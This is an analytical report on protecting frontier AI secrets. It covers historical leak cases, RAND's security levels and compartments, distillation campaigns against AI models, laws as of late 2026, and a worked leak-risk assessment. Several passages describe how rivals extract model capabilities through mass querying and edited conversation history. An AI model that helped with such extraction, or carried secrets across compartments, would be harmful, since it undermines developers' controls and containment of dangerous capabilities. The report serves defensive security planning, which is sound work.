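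Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology reached anyone else, so the leak may not have saved TSMC's rivals any time. But equipment makers sell to competing chipmakers, and investigators found TSMC files still in the subsidiary's cloud storage. A rival that hired the subsidiary's employees or hacked its systems could have obtained those files.

This case undermines the model's count of insiders. The model would have stopped counting Chen when he resigned, because he no longer had access to TSMC's systems, but he could still get secrets through friends inside for up to two years. The research on job mobility has the same limitation, since it records each departure once and can't measure what a former employee learns afterwards. AI researchers change jobs often and stay in touch, so the number of people who can get a secret is probably larger than the number with access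 to the systems that store it.

### Small firms in defence contracting

In July 2016 a hacker broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The firm was a subcontractor four levels below the main contracts. By the time the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, learned of the breach in November, the hacker had taken about 30 gigabytes of data. The files concerned the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several naval vessels. They were not classified, but American export rules restricted them.

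An official of the agency later described the firm's defences. One person, nine months into the job, looked after all its computers. The hacker got in through a year-old flaw in the helpdesk software, and every server had the same administrator password. Some internet-facing services still had default passwords such as "guest". An attacker in the lower grades of RAND's scale could have broken in. The Australian government did not publicly identify the hacker, and there is no public estimate of how much time the files saved anyone.

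This case fits both the weakest-firm assumption and the assumption about fixed costs well. The large companies that design these aircraft have whole security departments, while a single full-time network security employee would have been about a tenth of this firm's staff. However, the firm held only fragments. Thirty gigabytes of files may reveal a weakness or help an engineer with one component, but nobody could build an F-35 from them. A very large number of defence contractors hold secrets that overlap fairly little, and under those conditions the model predicts many small leaks and few complete ones.

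Small firms can lose secrets through insiders too. *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, describes an engineer at a Southern California company who stole technology for detecting missile launches. The judge sentenced him to 46 months.

To address weak security among its suppliers, the Pentagon began writing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification into contracts in November 2025. To win a contract, a company needs a certificate for the level the contract requires, and a main contractor has to require the appropriate level from its subcontractors. The costs in the table are the Pentagon's estimates for a small firm.

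| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | Who checks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year | About $6,000 a year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | Usually an outside assessor, every three years | About $105,000 per three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information that leading states are likely to target | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | About $2.7 million to set up the extra protections, then $490,000 a year |

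The rule phases these demands in, and from 10 November 2026 new contracts are generally due to require an outside assessment at level 2. The Pentagon expected about 77,000 companies to need one. Level 2 requires companies to fix known software flaws and control administrator accounts, among other things, so a firm that met it would have been much harder to break into than the Australian one.

The estimate for level 2 covers only the assessment and the yearly confirmations. It leaves out the cost of the protections themselves because earlier contracts already required them, though many firms had never fully installed them. Even without that cost, small companies would pay far more per employee, because the costs are largely fixed. A firm of 50 would pay about $700 per employee per year. The total estimate for a larger company is only slightly higher, about $118,000, so a company of 5,000 would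 pay about $8 per employee per year.

Some small suppliers may decide that defence work is no longer worth it. That would remove firms with weak security but leave the Pentagon more dependent on the rest. A government that imposed similar rules on AI developers and their contractors would face the same trade-off, although a well-funded AI lab could afford even level 3 more easily than a machine shop.

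### How far these cases apply to AI

All five cases involve known leaks, so they can't show how often secrets leak. Some secrets last for decades. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers worked out the principles of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately. Their work stayed secret until 1997, with no known leak. But American academics had independently found the same methods by 1977, so the secrecy gave Britain a lead of about four years.

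Undiscovered leaks distort the record in the other direction. FAS suggested in 1994 that perhaps ten Western scientists who had spied for the Soviet Union were still unknown. Even known spies may never face trial. American officials did not prosecute Hall, because a trial would have revealed that they could read Soviet messages. Klehr and Haynes write in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that the chemist Clarence Hiskey also escaped punishment, although the FBI and army intelligence had identified him as a spy. Recipients hide leaks as well. Jeon admitted that CXMT told staff to assume Samsung and South Korean intelligence were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols on WeChat if they were arrested.

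State programmes also differ from companies that sell to the public. The Manhattan Project had no customers who could query its product millions of times, so its history includes nothing like distillation. Its spies risked execution and acted mostly out of conviction, whereas an AI employee who takes a method to a competitor risks a lawsuit and may get a large pay rise. The rate of leaks to domestic rivals per insider could therefore be well above even the Los Alamos figure. The rate of leaks to a hostile state could be below it, since no foreign government today has as much support among American researchers as the Soviet Union had among scientists in the 1940s.

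Many AI insights are also easier to pass on than the secrets in these cases. Khan needed drawings and a hundred suppliers, and CXMT allegedly needed a 600-step plan and the engineers to run it. A researcher can explain a new training method in a conversation, and stolen weights are a finished product that a thief with enough chips could be using within weeks. The long delays between theft and use in the nuclear and chip cases are therefore a poor guide to U for AI. A leak also saves less time in AI, because it can't save more than the recipient would have needed alone. Soviet scientists had perhaps six years of work ahead of them in 1945, but an AI developer ten months behind can save ten months at most.

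## Choosing protective measures and testing whether they hold

Some of the strongest protections, such as shielded buildings, take years to set up. A developer with a lead of four to ten months can't wait that long, so it has to order them before it knows what secrets it will have, and rely on quicker measures until they are ready.

### RAND's five levels

Each insight security level is meant to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade, and each includes everything in the levels below it. The levels assume that the company already protects its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company that thinks thieves mainly want its weights can reasonably choose, for example, level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

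| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Cost in speed and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Lone amateur | Software that detects intruders on the network and on important computers | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professional hacker working alone | Encrypted disks, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers, a channel for whistle-blowers | Low |
| ISL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Formal compartments, background checks, software that flags unusual behaviour, a ban on personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
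| ISL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Networks with no internet connection, two-person access, soundproof rooms, travel approval, review of publications | Changes how the whole organisation works |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Isolated buildings, government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, without exceptions |

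A company at ISL4 can "likely" stop most of the operations it faces, but at ISL5 this is only plausible. Nobody has a complete set of measures for ISL5 yet, either. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a group is still writing a standard for it.

For most developers, the realistic next step is ISL3, which resembles what careful defence contractors already do. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels. At higher levels, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. Neither side disputed that strict security slows research, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were valuable enough to justify it.

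### How compartments work

Employees keep what they know when they resign, so a company can only limit, before they leave, how many people know each secret and how much of it each person knows. This is the main reason compartmentalisation is the central principle of RAND's scheme.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that has found a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

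With no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. ISL1 adds encryption and logs, but Chen can still open the other team's files, and so can a thief with any employee's password. At ISL2 she has to ask her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary of how the results vary with the data, which answers her question without revealing the recipe.

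At ISL3 each team's compartment has a codeword, and software enforces the boundary. The system logs the summary and raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. A spy who asked several teams for material would set off several alerts. At ISL4 two people have to approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that identifies it as hers. At ISL5 Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary in an isolated building, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her team on a storage device under a two-person rule.

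Much of the gain comes at ISL2, because from that level onwards Chen never sees the recipe and so can't sell it, mention it at a party or take it to a new job. At ISL2, the boundary depends only on managers' judgement. The later levels mostly protect it against people who are trying to cross it.

Compartments do little to protect a trick like gradient clipping, because everyone who runs training needs to know it. They also prevent people from helping each other by chance. If Chen had read the recipe, she might have spotted a mistake in it. Oppenheimer let the Los Alamos scientists talk freely because he wanted this kind of help.

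AI agents make the boundaries between teams harder to keep, since they can carry secrets from one team to another. Fortune (2026) calls this a catch-22, because an assistant that has seen too little can't do its job. A company can give each compartment its own agent and its own copy of the model, but an agent that can't read the rest of the codebase will miss faults that cross team boundaries. At ISL4, RAND's scheme bans coding assistants that run on another company's servers. This ban would hurt a small lab far more than a frontier developer that has its own model.

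### What secrecy costs a firm

Companies had these problems long before AI. In *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, Liebeskind (1997) sorts firms' protective mechanisms into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation. In an AI company, a rule might forbid staff to discuss training methods outside the building. A compensation scheme might hand over shares gradually, so that anyone who leaves early loses some. Structural isolation covers compartments and separate sites.

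The three measures suit different kinds of leak. Rules work against carelessness, but they are hard to enforce once someone has left, especially in California. Pay can keep people from leaving, though a richer rival can offer to replace the shares they would lose. Isolation still works after someone resigns, because that person only knew part of the secret. Liebeskind concludes that keeping secrets is difficult and costly, and that firms can be expected to limit what they spend on it. Such a firm will protect a secret only up to what the secret is worth to it, which may be much less than the harm a leak would do to everyone else.

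Secrecy also has drawbacks for staff. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, argue that organisational secrecy creates social divides between the people who have to keep a secret and those who don't. Researchers who dislike being left out may leave and take what they do know with them.

A security measure that slows research is worth accepting if it protects more of a company's lead than the slowdown takes away. Suppose a leak would cut the lead from ten months to four, a loss of six months, and a measure slows research by 10 per cent, or roughly 1.2 months a year. If the measure lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 50 to 20 per cent, it saves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months on average, and the company gains. If the chance falls only from 22 to 9 per cent, the measure saves 0.8 months, and the company loses more of its lead than it protects. For a dangerous capability that already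 exists, the slowdown weakens the company's competitive position but doesn't shorten containment, because slower research doesn't bring outsiders any closer to that capability.

### Measures for one or a few large firms

A large developer has the most to gain from sharing its secrets with fewer people. In the leakage model, cutting a single firm's insiders from 10,000 to 200 lowers its chance of a leak within a year from 22 to 5 per cent. If the staff leaked as often as the scientists at Los Alamos, the same cut would lower the chance from 96 to 11 per cent. The measure therefore helps most when staff are less discreet than the company assumed.

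Limits on access tend to loosen over time. Each exception seems reasonable when a manager grants it, and people seldom lose access when a project ends. A list of names with an expiry date for each helps, because someone then has to justify every renewal. Some secrets can't be kept to a short list, since a training pipeline may need several hundred engineers. And if only a dozen people know a method, a rival that can identify them can try to hire one.

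Internal compartments suit the pipeline better, because each engineer can work on one part. A spy then has to succeed several times to steal all of it, and at the highest level RAND expects the cost of an attack to grow with the number of compartments. Executives, system administrators and others who can see into several compartments remain weak points. A recruiter as patient as CXMT could also still hire someone from each compartment.

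Outside checks matter more when there are few firms, since a lone developer has no competitors to warn it or serve as a comparison. At ISL4, RAND's scheme calls for independent testers who try to break through each compartment's boundary. Testers who copy secrets to their own computers become another holder of those secrets, and several AI companies already share vendors. In the leakage model, ten testers who work only on the developer's machines add 0.0002 leaks a year, while a testing firm that keeps its own copy adds another 0.05, about 250 times as much. The developer can keep testers on site to avoid that added risk without controlling what they report. A developer that chooses and pays its own testers may prefer lenient ones, so a regulator should choose them.

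### Measures for many small firms

When there are many firms, an attacker can pick the weakest, and a common security minimum addresses this directly. ISL2 would be a cheap minimum, but it isn't designed to stop insiders or organised gangs. A sensitive capability therefore calls for ISL3, though even a well-enforced ISL3 wouldn't stop a capable state. A minimum fails if firms only fill in the forms, which is why the Pentagon's certification rules require outside assessors for many contractors. It can also push small labs to leave the market or join a large one.

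The government could provide much of the security that small labs can't afford, including staff vetting, intelligence about attacks and people to watch their networks. Twenty labs that each keep two people on watch at all times would need about 200 staff in total. A shared centre might do the same work with about 50. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a push towards the highest security level, which RAND doubts companies can reach alone.

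Government help could create problems of its own. The watch centre would hold information about every lab's weaknesses in one place. Security clearance could take months, and many researchers from abroad would never get it. At ISL5, RAND envisages access only for people cleared by a single country. A lab might also hide a breach from an agency that can fine it or cancel its contracts, so the people who help with security should be separate from those who enforce the law.

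A third option is secure shared computing, in which small labs would train and run their models in one well-guarded data centre and the weights would never leave it. This protects weights well and costs each lab little, but it doesn't stop researchers from leaking what they remember. Like any shared supplier, it suits labs that hold the same secret better than labs whose secrets differ. The operator shouldn't be a competitor, and the centre needs a backup site so that one act of sabotage doesn't stop twenty companies.

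Joint reporting of attacks costs the least, and it can expose copiers who spread their accounts over several providers. It works only if providers report quickly, use a common format and include attacks that embarrass them. The records also contain customers' data, and a competitor could learn from them what each customer uses. An intermediary can reduce both problems by collecting only payment details, network addresses and request patterns, and returning only matches.

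### Laws and policy tools in December 2026

American policy this year has concentrated on distillation. On 23 April the White House issued a memo on the Chinese campaigns, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* analyses. The memo commits the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it sets no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls for specific accountability measures and for policy that connects distillation with access to advanced chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as an escalation of technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress.

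The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, as well as the networks that supply them with fake accounts. The government would publish a list of the offenders. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze their property. Freezing property would be optional, which Just Security argues would give the president something to bargain with. The required investigation may be as useful as the penalties, because investigators would have to determine how much distillation contributed to each developer's models.

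The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April. In June its sponsor offered the whole text as an amendment to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It still wasn't law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak against large, state-linked campaigns, but recommends changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

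The penalties would also affect American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to listed developers, and companies that had built products on Chinese open-weight models could face questions about whether their licences were still lawful. A list of named companies would not reach every beneficiary, since other Chinese developers can learn from the models and papers that the named ones release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

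Companies have moved faster. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history they send back to Claude. Such edits could be used to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic has also separated its models from one another more strictly.

Joint reporting still faces legal doubt because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Just Security reported in the spring that AI companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. Narrow exchanges of security data would probably be lawful, but a court would judge each case on its facts, and cautious company lawyers prefer to avoid that risk. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the two American antitrust agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct proper information sharing, and Congress wrote protection for it into a statute the next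 year. The Just Security article recommended the same two steps for AI. A bill announced in October would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the computers they run on. Both laws mainly cover models, so they largely leave out training methods short enough for researchers to remember.

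California and the EU also treat small companies differently. California's publication duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, while the EU's main threshold is the amount of computing used in training. If a court split a large developer into ten, some of the successors could fall below California's revenue threshold while still holding the original weights. California's duty may not last, because a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. The bill would also give AI firms a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

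On 16 October, China also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still distil Chinese models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. Exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

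These rules could help contain a dangerous capability, because a licence requirement gives Beijing a chance to stop the release of an open-weight model. It is unclear whether officials would use that chance for safety, since the ministry presents preventing misuse as only one of its aims.

| Tool | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Policy since April 2026 | No penalties |
| Model theft bill | Not law by mid-November 2026 | Reaches only named companies and their affiliates |
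| Antitrust protection for sharing | Requested in spring 2026 | Lawyers remain cautious without it |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Misses insights and developers with low revenue |
| EU AI Act | In force | Says little about insights |
| China's export controls | Draft, with advance registration | Leaves out online access |

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

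The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. OpenAI may have been responding to a real breach, since a developer can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. But the dismissals can silence other staff even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what they are allowed to share will share much less than the policies permit, and evaluators depend on them to learn what a company doesn't want to disclose.

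Security measures that catch spies can also expose staff who criticise the company. RAND's scheme includes monitoring staff communications and reviewing what staff publish at ISL4, although it also requires protection for whistle-blowers from ISL2 upwards. California's law protects certain safety staff who report grave dangers to the authorities or within the company, but reports to a private evaluator such as METR fit neither category. A company could remove much of the doubt about what staff may tell evaluators by listing in advance which facts they may always give to a named evaluator, such as test failures and incidents, and which technical details need permission. Someone outside the research managers' chain of command should handle disputes, because those managers have the most to lose from a bad report.

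### A worked assessment

Suppose a country's AI industry consists of five developers of equal size, and one of them has trained a model that reliably writes complete exploits. The rates in this example are illustrative.

The asset is the skill, which exists in the weights and in a compact training method that 150 people know. The most worrying recipient is a foreign developer that publishes its models' weights, because criminals would have the skill soon afterwards. The protective measures must delay a leak by eight months, the time software owners need to repair the flaws that the model can find.

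The foreign developer would need ten months to develop the capability on its own, or two months to use anything that leaks. If a leak happens after L months, containment lasts T = min(10, L + 2) months, so a leak before the end of month six would make it shorter than the required eight. If the foreign developer needed only seven months on its own, no security measure could extend containment to eight, and the money would be better spent on faster repairs.

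| Channel to the foreign developer | Expected leaks per year | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, if the model is on general sale | 1.20 | 45% |
| Staff who move, directly or through a domestic rival | 0.10 | 5% |
| Theft and loose talk at the developer | 0.09 | 4% |
| Contractors and hosts | 0.05 | 2% |
| Publication, which the developer has ruled out | 0 | 0% |
| All channels | 1.44 | 51% |

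The first rate assumes a serious copying campaign every two months, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. Halving the risk of theft would lower the total chance of a leak only from 51 to 50 per cent. The developer should instead sell the model only to vetted defenders for the first six months. If that cuts leaks through outputs to 0.06 a year, the total rate falls to 0.30 a year and the chance of a leak falls to 14 per cent. Theft and staff moves are then the largest remaining channels, and stricter compartments become worth paying for.

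The other four developers can undo this. If one of them reaches the same skill after three months and puts its model on general sale, the chance of a leak within the six months rises to 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if it also restricts sales. The measure therefore has to cover the whole industry. Five competitors who agreed to withhold a product could face an antitrust case, so the restriction would be safer as a government rule. A single merged developer wouldn't need the rule, but someone would still have to enforce the restriction.

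The developer then has to watch for failure. One sign is a foreign model that matches its results too soon. Suppose the chance of a match by month five is 10 per cent without a leak and 60 per cent with one. Starting from a 14 per cent belief in a leak, an early match raises it to

(0.14 × 0.6) / (0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.1) = 49 per cent

An early match is a reason to investigate possible copying, but it could easily be the result of independent discovery. The matching model's weaknesses may help to show which happened, because a copy often shares the original's odd mistakes.

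Unusual account traffic can give an earlier warning. A developer with a few hundred vetted customers can investigate any account that suddenly sends thousands of similar requests for one narrow skill, or that is busy while its owner's staff are asleep. Inside the company, the equivalent sign is one person or agent collecting material from several compartments.

Planted markers give the strongest evidence of a leak. RAND suggests "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a secret that the company can recognise elsewhere. The developer could give each team a copy of the training method with a different last digit in a setting where that digit makes no difference. If one of those numbers appears in a foreign developer's code, the developer can tell which copy leaked. Suppose a marker would turn up after 30 per cent of leaks, and by coincidence in only one in a thousand cases where nothing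 leaked. Finding it would raise the probability of a leak from 14 to 98 per cent. The developer won't find the marker if the thief retunes the setting or publishes nothing.

Seeing none of the three signs is therefore only mildly reassuring. If together they would reveal half of all leaks, their absence lowers the estimated probability of a leak from 14 to about 8 per cent.

The developer should decide in advance how it will respond to each sign. After an early match, it might search internally and check with the other four developers. It should treat a marker found abroad as a leak the same day, even though the culprit is still unknown. It would tell the other four and the government, and software owners would start with the most dangerous flaws, because they could have as little as two months left.
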